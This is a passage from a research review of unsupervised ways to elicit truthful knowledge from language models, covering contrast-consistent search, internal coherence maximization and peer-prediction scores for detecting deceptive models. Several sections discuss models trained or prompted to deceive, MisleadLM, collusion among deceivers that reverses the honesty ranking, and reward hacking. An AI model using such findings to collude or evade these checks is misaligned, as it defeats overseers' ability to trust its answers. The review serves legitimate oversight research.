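CCS was also sensitive to question format. On Mistral-7B, it closed 67% of the gap when every question had the same format, but none of it when the questions used a mix of ten or more formats. Adding a standard closing question, "Is the statement factually correct?", raised this to 52%.

People know the answers to all the test questions, so the experiment can't show whether a probe detects the model's knowledge or its prediction of what a competent person would say.

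Later work has not removed the need for supervision. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS needs someone to construct clear positive and negative cases. In tests on harder datasets, Canavan and colleagues still used correct answers to decide which end of each direction meant "true". They also read the activations from the layer where CCS had done best on unmodified mathematics problems.

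## Internal coherence maximization and its stress tests

Contrast-consistent search depends on a rule of logic that many features besides the truth obey. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) adds a second requirement, that a model's answers to different questions should help predict one another. The method, called internal coherence maximization (ICM), is a form of unsupervised elicitation, meaning that it draws labels out of a model without being given any correct ones. It works on pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants.

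### Labels that predict one another

ICM starts with a set of claims, such as "Response A is more helpful than Response B", and looks for the best way to label each one true or false. To score a set of labels, the researchers take one claim at a time, show the model all the others with their labels, and read off the probability that the model gives to the remaining label. The sum of the logarithms is the mutual predictability of the labelled set D:

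P(D) = Σ log p(label of claim i | claim i, all the other labelled claims).

They also count the logical contradictions, I(D), and combine the two:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

The weight α starts at 50, and the researchers lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels. The logical rules are that two different answers to one math problem cannot both be correct, and that if A is better than B, then B is not better than A.

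Wen and colleagues give an example with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Four labellings obey the logical rule. Two of them are mixed, treating either honesty and cheating or lying and correct code as the harmless options, so one label is a poor guide to another. The other two are consistent, treating either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating as harmless. The model assigns a lower probability to the lying and cheating labels because it already associates harmlessness with honesty. ICM can therefore often tell "true" from "false", whereas reversing every label does not change the score in contrast-consistent search or graders' pay.

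The logical rules matter because a set of identical labels is very predictable. When Wen and colleagues removed them, ICM almost always gave every example the same label on one dataset, though it rarely did so on another.

### The search

With more than 2,000 claims, nobody can try every labelling. ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Choose eight claims, label them at random and remove any contradictions.
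2. Pick another claim, or return to one that already has a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, accept the change with probability exp(−d/T).

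The temperature, T, falls from 10 at the first step to about 1.3 at the thousandth. The search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 with a probability of 61% at the first step and 2% at the thousandth. Accepting some such changes early helps the search leave a labelling that is better than its neighbours but not the best available. In a test where all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

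### How well the labels worked

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on labels the models had produced themselves. They used the 8-billion-parameter version to check solutions to GSM8K school mathematics problems and the 70-billion-parameter version for everything else. The table gives percentage accuracy on new examples.

| Task | ICM labels | Human or benchmark labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
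|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | Not tested |

The researchers at first thought these results were too good to be true. They reran the method from a file without any labels, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code on another model.

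The blog-post result is the best evidence that ICM can go beyond human judgment, since five human annotators were right only 60% of the time. The Alpaca result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training labels came from one annotator per item and the test labels from a vote of four. A model could therefore beat the training labels by predicting average human opinion.

In an independent test on moral questions, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei found that ICM reproduced crowdsourced judgments with at least 81% accuracy on four models. This is a success if the goal is to recover what people think, but again it doesn't show what ICM would do where people are wrong.

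Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a version of ICM that replaces long prompts with fine-tuning. It divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses that model to relabel the part left out. They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses with this method, trained a reward model on the labels, and used the reward model to train the assistant. On average, a separate production reward model scored the assistant as highly as one trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code. With an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the unsupervised assistant had beaten its human-supervised counterpart.

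### The poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun. That poem always counted as the better one, but the prompt asked which poem was better without mentioning the preference. ICM did no better than guessing.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the method cannot find a concept unless it is salient to the pretrained model. But "mentions the sun" is a simple pattern, and a model that saw enough examples could probably learn it. The model had no reason to connect that pattern with the word "better". The sun is like the typeface in the peer-grading example, except that here the designer wants it. ICM relies on the prompt and the model's understanding of it to choose among concepts, so it can fail when they favor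 a concept other than the one the designer wants.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, exploited this dependence on the prompt by using ICM to label survey answers as a given group would, such as Democrats, Republicans or the people of a particular country. They then put the labelled answers in a prompt as examples. On questions from a survey of many countries, a Llama model given these examples predicted a country's most common answer 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from the real survey data. A single model can therefore produce many coherent sets of answers to much the same questions. When the prompt asks for the truth, coherence alone does not guarantee that the labels represent the model's knowledge rather than the views of some group described in its training data.

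### One respondent and many questions

Peer prediction compares different respondents' answers to the same question, while ICM compares one model's answers to different questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule subtracts agreement across different essays as chance. ICM instead rewards any pattern that runs through the answers, and it uses logical rules to exclude the simplest one.

In ICM, the search procedure sets all the labels, so nobody has an incentive to lie or to be honest. In peer prediction, honest graders can remain in equilibrium even when they would all score higher by following the typeface, because no grader gains by switching alone. The peer-prediction theorems that Qiu and colleagues proved for language models likewise cover a single deceptive model, not a group that colludes. ICM's search, however, can change many labels over time and is designed to move to higher-scoring labellings.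 The true labelling therefore needs to score higher than any other the search can reach, a requirement closer to Pareto dominance than to equilibrium.

Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to each of 100 quality labels, given the other labels. If the labels followed the typeface instead, it could assign 99% to each. Mutual predictability is then 100 · log 0.8 = −22.3 for quality and 100 · log 0.99 = −1.0 for the typeface, so ICM favors the typeface labels. The logical rules don't help, because labeling the serif essay as better never produces a contradiction when only one essay in each pair is in serif type. The model's prior that "better" rarely means "in serif type" could help, because it makes the typeface labels less probable, especially when the model has seen few examples.

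*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the log-probability of a whole set of answers when the model gives them one after another, each conditioned on those before it. Mutual predictability is similar, but conditions each answer on all the others. A coherent set takes few bits to describe, so maximizing coherence favours simple explanations over long lists of exceptions.

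In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. For burgers, 35% use mustard and 35% something else, and for fries, 35% use ketchup and 35% something else. Among people who avoid mayonnaise, the two choices are independent, so each combination without mayonnaise has a probability of 17.5%. Mayonnaise is therefore the least common choice for each food, but mayonnaise on both is the most common combination. Similarly, coherence can correct a mistaken answer that doesn't fit with the rest. It can also favour a false doctrine with closely connected parts over true beliefs that are individually more common but less closely related.

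In reply to this objection, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues argue that pretraining on a large amount of factual text makes most coherent falsehoods improbable. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. Their reply is strongest for eccentric theories and weakest for mistakes that most people make, since those are also common in the training text.

They also prove a lower bound on accuracy, which is higher when the true answers are more coherent under the model. The bound assumes some labelled examples and is very loose. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the model can predict each true answer from the earlier ones with 93% probability. Their formula would require about 10,000 labelled examples to guarantee 80% accuracy with 95% confidence.

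One of their experiments is closer to peer prediction. They had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them separately. The researchers then measured how much more probable a group of about five related solutions became when the judge scored them together, and found a larger increase for the honest solutions. Subtracting the separate probabilities removes credit for sounding plausible, much as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule removes credit for chance agreement. The researchers caution that deception may look different when a model has not been prompted to deceive.

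### Simpler methods that do almost as well

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, asked which parts of ICM produce its results. They built simpler methods from its other components and left out the explicit search for mutually predictable labels:

- **Random examples.** Put a few claims with random labels in the prompt, which shows the model the form of the task.
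- **Consistency.** Where two labels contradict each other, keep the one that the model is more confident about.
- **Bootstrapping.** Use the model's first answers as examples in the next prompt, and repeat.
- **Confident bootstrapping.** Do the same, but keep only the most confident answers.

On Alpaca, the model given one randomly labelled example came within a percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, its accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with 16 correct ones, and two rounds of bootstrapping helped close the gap. Fine-tuning on the model's first answers, after removing contradictions, nearly matched fine-tuning on correct labels for both datasets, but not for TruthfulQA.

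Shrivastava and colleagues found that ICM's consistency rule leaked information about the answers in TruthfulQA. The rule required two answers to a question to have the same label whenever their correct labels were the same. For a question with several false answers, the model in effect learned that they were all true or all false, so one obviously false answer was enough to label the others false. Without this leak, ICM's success on TruthfulQA would be the best sign that it selects true answers over popular errors.

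The researchers had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. They used the original code and settings, and other researchers told them of similar problems. The search also took hours on four high-end processors for those 256 examples, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

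These results weaken the case for the search procedure more than the case for coherence. Shrivastava and colleagues note that bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly, and Qiu, Ismail and colleagues prove that a simple form of bootstrapping approximates their coherence objective under certain conditions. Wen and colleagues had also found that ICM's labels worked substantially better as examples in a prompt than equally accurate labels with random errors. Mahbub and colleagues found the same on their survey questions, with a difference of about eight points. Still, a participant in the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* who mentored follow-up work became more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential.

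With more than ten times as much training data, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about ten percentage points, while most of the simple methods either did not improve or fell to between 50% and 55%.

Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that matching a few thousand correct labels on these datasets is not a demanding test. They see no strong reason to expect the simple methods to extract superhuman knowledge from very powerful models, because some human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong. A model trained on human writing learns those beliefs well, and labels based on them would predict one another. Testing for this problem requires datasets in which something other than the truth is easy to find.

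### The professor's opinion

Canavan and colleagues built such datasets and published the results in February 2026. They tested bootstrapping instead of ICM itself, because bootstrapping had produced similarly accurate labels at much lower cost. They also tested contrast-consistent search, PCA, and a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probe is an "easy-to-hard" method, which relies on what a model learns from easy cases carrying over to hard ones.

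The first experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and math problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model had to judge whether the first solution was more correct than the second. The researchers made one randomly chosen solution in each pair stand out, so that the change carried no information about which was correct.

| What they added | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
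| A line saying that a professor's answer agrees with the chosen solution | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra full stops, question marks and exclamation marks | Most stayed within 5 points |
| A change to the past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |

The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion does the most damage because it is the most salient to the model. They did not measure salience separately, so this is only an after-the-fact explanation of the ranking. Unlike the other two distractions, expert opinion is normally good evidence. A model that cannot solve a problem is right to consider it, and nothing in the prompt shows that this professor is guessing. The test is therefore a fair stand-in for human belief, which is also usually right.

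The other tests did not need artificial distractions. One used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with accuracy and political leaning unrelated. Every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, and all but the ensembles of PCA probes still did when it asked whether the statement was factually correct. A model of this size may not know whether many of the statements are accurate, so missing knowledge, rather than the elicitation method, could explain some of the failure. But a user without labels would see confident answers in either case.

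The comments came from news sites, and some were toxic, sexually explicit or both. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapping followed toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. The model can read both features from the text, so missing knowledge is less likely to explain the failure. Bootstrapping had followed political leaning in the previous test, and the PCA ensembles that resisted political leaning followed toxicity here, so no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method passed both tests.

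Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalisation. It had helped considerably against random words but made no appreciable difference against the professor's opinion, with either contrast-consistent search or PCA.

Two further tests covered other conditions that real data may not meet. When trained on computer commands that were at least 99% safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the larger Llama model distinguished malicious commands well. However, some probes did surprisingly well after training only on wrong mathematics solutions. On a mixture of mathematics and political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident about politics as about mathematics. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping ended up labelling every liberal opinion as correct.

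### Two possible remedies

If the most prominent feature is the wrong one, a collection of probes might still include the right one. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading PCA directions. They added the probes one by one, reversing any that agreed with the group on half the examples or fewer. This worked for the political statements when they used PCA directions, but not for the comments.

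A vote of this kind cannot separate the truth from other signals that many probes share. If many probes partly detect the professor's opinion, reversing those that disagree makes the ensemble track that opinion more strongly, just as a majority vote among graders would amplify the influence of the typeface if most of them had noticed it.

The other hope is to use easy labelled examples to choose among the features that unsupervised methods find. One version trains a single probe, using the contrast-consistent search loss on the hard questions and correct labels on the easy ones. Another keeps an ensemble of probes but gives more weight to those that do well on the number comparisons. Under the researchers' formula, a probe that ranks a true comparison above a false one 90% of the time gets about 20 times the weight of one that does so 60% of the time.

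This idea is more promising because it brings in information from outside the unlabelled data. A probe for punctuation should do poorly at comparing numbers. But easy labels cannot rule out a probe for human belief, because people also know which of two numbers is larger. In the experiments, the combined methods sometimes did better than their parts, but none was reliable across all the tests.

### Failures that nobody would notice

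Unsupervised methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels, but without those labels nobody can measure the methods' accuracy. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method's inadequacy could go unnoticed until it failed catastrophically, for example if a company used it to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss. Good results on ordinary benchmarks would give false reassurance.

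When Shrivastava and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce ICM, they could see the labels' accuracy fall from 75% to 46% because they had the correct answers. They would also have needed those answers to stop the search when accuracy peaked, so they considered it unfair to report the peak accuracy as ICM's performance.

Some checks do not need labels. Removing the professor's opinion from the prompt and counting how many answers change would expose that distraction, and a similar comparison can reveal sycophancy. But someone has to suspect the feature first, and editing the prompt cannot remove a belief that the model absorbed from its training text.

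The tests are limited because they used models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current ones. Greater ability could make the truth easier to find, but it could also make a model better at representing what people believe. The models also answered without writing out their reasoning, and a model that could work through a school mathematics problem would have much less need for a professor's opinion.

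Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning either, although Wen and colleagues obtained their main results with it. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, provide indirect evidence about what training on imperfect labels does. They studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and measured how closely the direction in which faulty rewards would move a model matches the direction in which correct rewards would move it, where 1 means the same direction. The value stayed at about 1 when they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, but fell to 0.29 when they reversed the same share by a rule based on response length. When the rule reversed 31% of the rewards, the value was slightly negative.

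Random errors cancel out over many problems, but errors that follow a shared rule add up. Even so, coherent labels have been found to make better examples than equally accurate labels with random errors, probably because they teach one concept clearly. This helps if the concept is close to the right one and does harm if it is a rule such as "longer is better" or "agree with the professor". Wilson and colleagues found that majority votes on mathematics mostly produced random errors, but they expect label-free training to do worse where many people share a misconception. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another risk on difficult problems, where the most popular answer is more often wrong. Rewarding that answer makes the model give it more often, so the next vote has a larger majority but is no more accurate.

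## Language models scored by how well their answers predict each other

With several models, a designer can use the original form of peer prediction, in which different respondents answer the same question. Long written answers make this difficult because no designer can work out in advance how often each possible pair of texts will occur together. A language model can estimate this because it assigns a probability to any text by multiplying its probabilities for each successive word or part of a word.

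### Scoring written reviews

Lu and colleagues adapted Miller and colleagues' 2005 mechanism to written reviews, scoring each review by how well it predicted another. The original mechanism required the designer to know the prior, which Lu and colleagues replaced with a language model.

Lu and colleagues' guarantee depends on how accurate the model's predictions are. If its probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε (measured by the standard divergence between distributions), and the other reviewer is careful and honest, no dishonest report gains more than ε. They call this a strong assumption.

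Lu and colleagues tested the score by making real reviews worse. When they swapped a review of a machine-learning paper for one of a different paper, the score fell 85% of the time. Deleting every other sentence lowered it 62% of the time. For Yelp restaurant reviews, the figures were 67% and 55%, perhaps because those reviews are shorter and more varied. The reviewers had no incentive to score well when they wrote, and the researchers leave open how people would try to manipulate the score.

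### Source, target and expert

Qiu and colleagues applied a similar score to language models in January 2026. They introduce it in their conference slides with the rolling-circle question, to which the obvious answer is three and the correct answer is four. The question appeared on a 1982 American college-entrance test, whose writers got it wrong.

Better-informed people can predict the common mistake, but people who make that mistake can't predict the better-informed answer. Someone who can't solve a problem could therefore compare two people's expertise by asking each to predict the other's answer. But a dishonest participant could predict the other person's answer accurately and give a random answer of her own, which the other person couldn't predict.

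Qiu and colleagues avoid this by having a third party make the predictions. There are three roles:

- The **source** is the participant whose answer receives the score.
- The **target** is another participant.
- The **expert** is a separate model that predicts the target's answer, with and without seeing the source's.

The source receives

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

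The participants take turns as source and target. The designer can also reward the expert for accurate predictions, using the logarithmic scoring rule, but the experiments didn't need this.

In the running example, an expert who expects honest graders gives each mark a 50% chance alone and a 68% chance after seeing a matching mark. A match therefore scores log(0.68/0.5) = 0.307 nats, and a mismatch scores log(0.32/0.5) = −0.446 nats.

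| What the graders do | What the expert expects | Average score of the source |
|---|---|---|
| All are honest | Honest marks | 0.066 |
| The source always says "good", the others are honest | Honest marks | −0.069 |
| The source reverses her marks, the others are honest | Honest marks | −0.205 |
| All always say "good" | Honest marks | 0.307 |
| All always say "good" | Always "good" | 0 |
| All follow the typeface | Honest marks | 0.307 |
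| All follow the typeface | Marks that follow the typeface | 0.693 |

The score keeps rewarding the answer "good" until the expert has learned that everyone always says it. In the experiments, the expert's prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob, who answer independently. It includes both students' answers to three earlier questions so that the expert can learn their habits. The researchers measure the probability that the expert assigns to Bob's exact text. Most answers were 300 to 1,000 words long and included the reasoning, so the reasoning affects the score far more than the final answer does.

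The subtraction in the formula removes the asymmetry that made the circle question useful. By Bayes' rule, seeing the source's answer changes the probability of the target's answer by the same factor as seeing the target's answer changes the probability of the source's. An ideal expert would therefore give both members of a pair the same score, and a better-informed participant could stand out only through comparisons with other participants. If the members of a group of two get different scores, the difference must arise because the real expert departs from this ideal or because of the implementation. For instance, the published algorithm also pairs each participant with itself, although the proofs do not.

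### What the two theorems cover

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior and that each participant has one private "personal answer". An honest participant gives that answer, while a deceptive one gives some function of it. Under these assumptions, Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers and honest predictions form an equilibrium with the highest expected payoff of any equilibrium.

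The second half of the proof applies the data-processing inequality twice. If s and t are two participants' personal answers and f and g are their strategies, then

I(s; t) ≥ I(f(s); t) ≥ I(f(s); g(t)).

As with the rules for many questions, the inequality does not apply if graders have the typeface as a second signal. Honest marking then scores 0.066 nats and following the typeface scores 0.693, so honest marking is no longer the highest-scoring equilibrium, as one would expect from Gao and colleagues' impossibility theorems.

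The theorem would hold again if everything a grader has seen were treated as one signal. But an honest report would then have to include both her mark and the typeface, and less than a tenth of its 0.759-nat score would come from quality. Long answers can contain a lot of this shared but irrelevant content. Qiu and colleagues filtered out caveats that would have revealed the deception but, unlike Lu and colleagues, did not standardise style.

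The theorem also guarantees the highest score to "any agent", but the proof covers only participants. Experts can score higher in an uninformative equilibrium. In the running example, an expert's expected score is −1.32 when everyone is honest and 0 when everyone always says "good", because constant answers are easy to predict.

This mechanism is based on an earlier one by Schoenebeck and Yu, which multiplied the second term of the source's score by 3. The source and expert's combined score was then twice the information that the answers share, so it was highest when they were honest. Qiu and colleagues dropped the multiplier to make the scores more stable. This makes no difference while the expert is fixed, as in their experiments, but it could matter if developers trained the expert too.

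The second theorem drops the common prior. Participants and experts instead draw their priors independently from the same population, and the expert probabilities are averaged before the score takes logarithms. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than ε by deviating alone, with probability at least 1 − δ if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

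[16 · (I₀ + L₀) / ε] · log[(I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ].

Here I₀ limits how strongly two answers can be related, L₀ limits how far two priors can disagree about an answer's probability, and |A| is the number of possible answers. The theorem does not guarantee that the honest equilibrium scores higher than other equilibria.

The theorem requires many participants and experts. In the running example, where I₀ is 0.446, it requires about 1,100 of each if priors differ by a factor of at most 1.5 and ε and δ are both 0.05. Yet 0.05 is already three-quarters of what an honest grader earns. If the possible answers are texts of up to about 1,000 characters, an example Qiu and colleagues give, the same limits would require about 1.4 million of each. Smaller groups may still work, but the theorem cannot explain results from groups of four.

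Neither theorem rewards a participant for revealing something that nobody else knows, because such information doesn't help predict anyone else's answer. The slides recommend a large and varied group, so that no participant can be sure they alone know something. They recommend the same approach to prevent collusion, but call both remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

### Undoing training in deception

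For their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, science, law, medicine and common knowledge. They rewrote multiple-choice questions to require free-form answers and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves.

The participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which had instructions to give false but convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about one-sixtieth of their size. The training had three steps:

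1. Fine-tune a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowers its accuracy.
2. Score the participants' answers to each question, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.
3. Train the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.

The model regained most of its lost accuracy. It regained less when the researchers ranked the answers by a judge model's ratings from 1 to 10, whether the judge was SmolLM-135M or a model with seven billion parameters.

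The experiment shows that a very weak model can provide a useful training signal without labels. But three of the four participants were honest, and the training restored an ability the model previously had. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the experiment doesn't show that the score can make a model more accurate than it originally was.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the method is robust against optimization pressure. Their experiment is a weak test of this because they scored all the answers before training. The model never received scores for its new answers, so it had little chance to learn what else the expert would reward. Rentschler and Roberts saw reward hacking only after training a model for a long time on an evaluator's verdicts on its latest answers.

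Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, used almost the same score in a different way. Three models of one to two billion parameters answer a problem in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the group's. Each earlier answer receives a score r for how much it raises its own author's probability of the final answer. The model then trains on its own answer with weight

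1 / (1 + exp(r / 3)),

so an answer that predicts the final one well has less influence. A score of 6 gives a weight of 0.12, and a score of −6 gives 0.88.

Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. Feng and colleagues say that larger updates bring a model closer to the group's answer. But the update makes the model more likely to repeat its own answer, so it is hard to see why this weighting would help. The gains could come from another part of the method, where the last model to answer trains on the final answer. None of the participants was deceptive, so the study doesn't test honesty.

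### Why a weaker expert can do better

Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores distinguish honest from deceptive answers. In the main tests, the participants were copies of one model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and only their instructions differed. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts from an answer's score whether its author was honest, and used the size of that model's errors as the measure.

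The scores revealed deception better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and they remained useful when the participants were more than 100 times larger. A judge model that rated answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

They explain this by comparing it to a court. A juror (the expert) tries to predict what a defendant (the target) will say, with the help of an informant (the source). A juror who can work out the answer alone hardly needs the informant, but a less capable juror has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony helps her a lot and false testimony badly misleads her. The gap between the scores of honest and deceptive informants is therefore wider when the juror is less capable.

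The account is plausible, but the detailed results are less regular than it suggests. The table shows how often the honest copy of a model scored higher than the deceptive copy. A rate of 50% would be expected by chance.

| Expert | Participants with 7 billion parameters (Qwen2.5) | Participants with 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 360 million | 79% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 80% | 67% |
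| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 77% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 44% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74% | 75% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 67% | 58% |

The three smallest experts did best against the larger participants. But the Qwen expert with seven billion parameters did best against participants one-fourteenth its size, and the one with three billion did no better than chance in either column. Size differences explain only part of these results. Qiu and colleagues advise choosing an expert by trying several on questions with known answers. This is sensible, but an expert chosen that way may do worse on questions that people can't check.

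Adding participants also made the scores more reliable, as did adding experts, provided that the smaller experts had more weight. Because of the extra comparisons, one run on all the questions took 20 to 80 hours of processor time, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge model.

### When half the group deceives

In groups with an honest majority, the score might simply reward answers that resemble most of the others. Qiu and colleagues recognised this and repeated the test with three different models, each in an honest and a deceptive version, and found that smaller experts still did better.

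They found the same pattern with MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive. This is better evidence than results from models told to deceive, because developers could produce a model like MisleadLM by accident.

When the researchers used a stronger expert, Mistral's seven-billion-parameter model, the result depended on how many of the group's four members were deceptive copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Honest answers scored higher with one deceptive copy. With two or three, deceptive answers scored higher, so a developer who trained the model on the highest-scoring answers would have trained it to deceive.

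SmolLM-360M did better as the expert. Honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones with one or two deceivers, but the results were mixed with three. The researchers also compared each participant's score with what it would have scored if it had switched between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same. By this measure, honesty scored higher overall even with three deceivers.

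The first comparison determines which answers training will favour, because the method builds its training pairs from the actual ranking. The second tests the incentive that the theorems describe, which is the incentive for one participant considering whether to deviate alone.

A majority can reverse the ranking. In the running example, suppose the deceivers reverse their marks and the expert expects everyone to be honest.

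| Deceivers among four graders | Average score of an honest grader | Average score of a deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.21 |
| 2 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 3 | −0.21 | −0.02 |

An expert who learned each grader's habits would give everyone 0.066, because a reversed mark contains as much information as an honest one. Neither expert favours honesty when most graders deceive. SmolLM-360M may have done better because its questions had many possible wrong answers, so two deceivers could tell different lies and fail to predict each other. Deceivers who agreed on a lie would not have this disadvantage. Qiu and colleagues didn't test this, and they name collusion as the main limitation of their theorems.

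### Where high scores go with wrong answers

An honest answer can still be wrong, so the researchers also compared the scores with accuracy. They used Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as participants and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model as the expert. The larger models tended to score higher. Average score and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.50 across all combinations of model and subject, but the correlation varied greatly by field.

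| Field | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues had also found that the scores were worse at detecting deception outside science and mathematics. They suggest that priors differ more in other fields, so the method needs a larger group.

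Another possibility is that general-knowledge questions invite misconceptions that many models share. Answers based on the same misconception would predict one another well despite being wrong. This is conjecture, since the study didn't check whether the high-scoring wrong answers agreed with one another.

The researchers also examined individual answers, using participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with whether an answer was correct.

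| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer-prediction score | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones with the two largest experts. Judges improved with size, and the largest judge did better than any of the peer-prediction experts. These results support using a judge when one of similar ability to the participants is available and trustworthy.

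Comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome explains little of the shortfall in correlation, although Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to it. A normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of 0.80 with correctness, and the comparison cannot turn a positive relation into a negative one.

The court comparison doesn't explain the negative values either. A juror who doesn't need testimony should score every informant near zero, without favouring the mistaken ones. The formula suggests a reason that nobody has tested. Agreement adds little to the probability of an answer the expert already expects, but it can add a lot to that of an unexpected one.

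Suppose an expert gives the correct answer a 90% chance and one popular mistake 10%. Seeing a correct answer from the source raises the correct answer's probability to 95%, and seeing the mistake lowers it to 45%. Two participants who are both right then score log(0.95/0.9) = 0.05, while two who both make the mistake score log(0.55/0.1) = 1.70. A mismatched pair scores −0.69. In a large group, mistaken answers score higher on average than correct ones once they make up more than about 24% of the total. A capable expert could therefore reward errors, because it already expects the correct answer and seeing one raises its probability only slightly.

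The same arithmetic can favour the correct answer. If the expert believes that the circle turns three times, participants who correctly answer four score higher once their share exceeds the same 24%. This resembles the surprisingly popular rule and fits the conjecture of Mytsyk and colleagues that rewarding rarer answers is what reduces sycophancy. But a correct participant needs at least one other participant to give the same answer. In a group of four, a lone participant who answers four scores −0.69 and the others score −0.20, so training would favour the answer three.

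All the deception in the study came from instructions or earlier training, and in every test some participants answered honestly. Qiu and colleagues did not test a false belief shared by all the participants. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that models predict one another's answers better than they identify the truth. If every participant honestly answers three, the score cannot rank one above another by their final answers. Differences in wording and reasoning would then decide which answers training favours.

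The slides propose adding people to the group, partly to make it more varied. This would help where people know something the models don't. But answers would then also be scored on how well they predict what the people say, and an answer that states what people believe would predict this well. For the SmartVault, that would reward the human simulator whenever the footage fools the people in the group.

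## Ensembles whose members make the same mistakes

Qiu and colleagues' score can expose a deceiver in a mostly honest group, but it can't detect an error when every model honestly gives the same wrong answer. How often that happens depends on whether the models are independent enough to serve as one another's peers.

### Honest, unanimous and wrong

Two respondents are conditionally independent given the truth if, once the right answer is known, one report is no help in predicting the other:

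P(x, y | truth) = P(x | truth) · P(y | truth).

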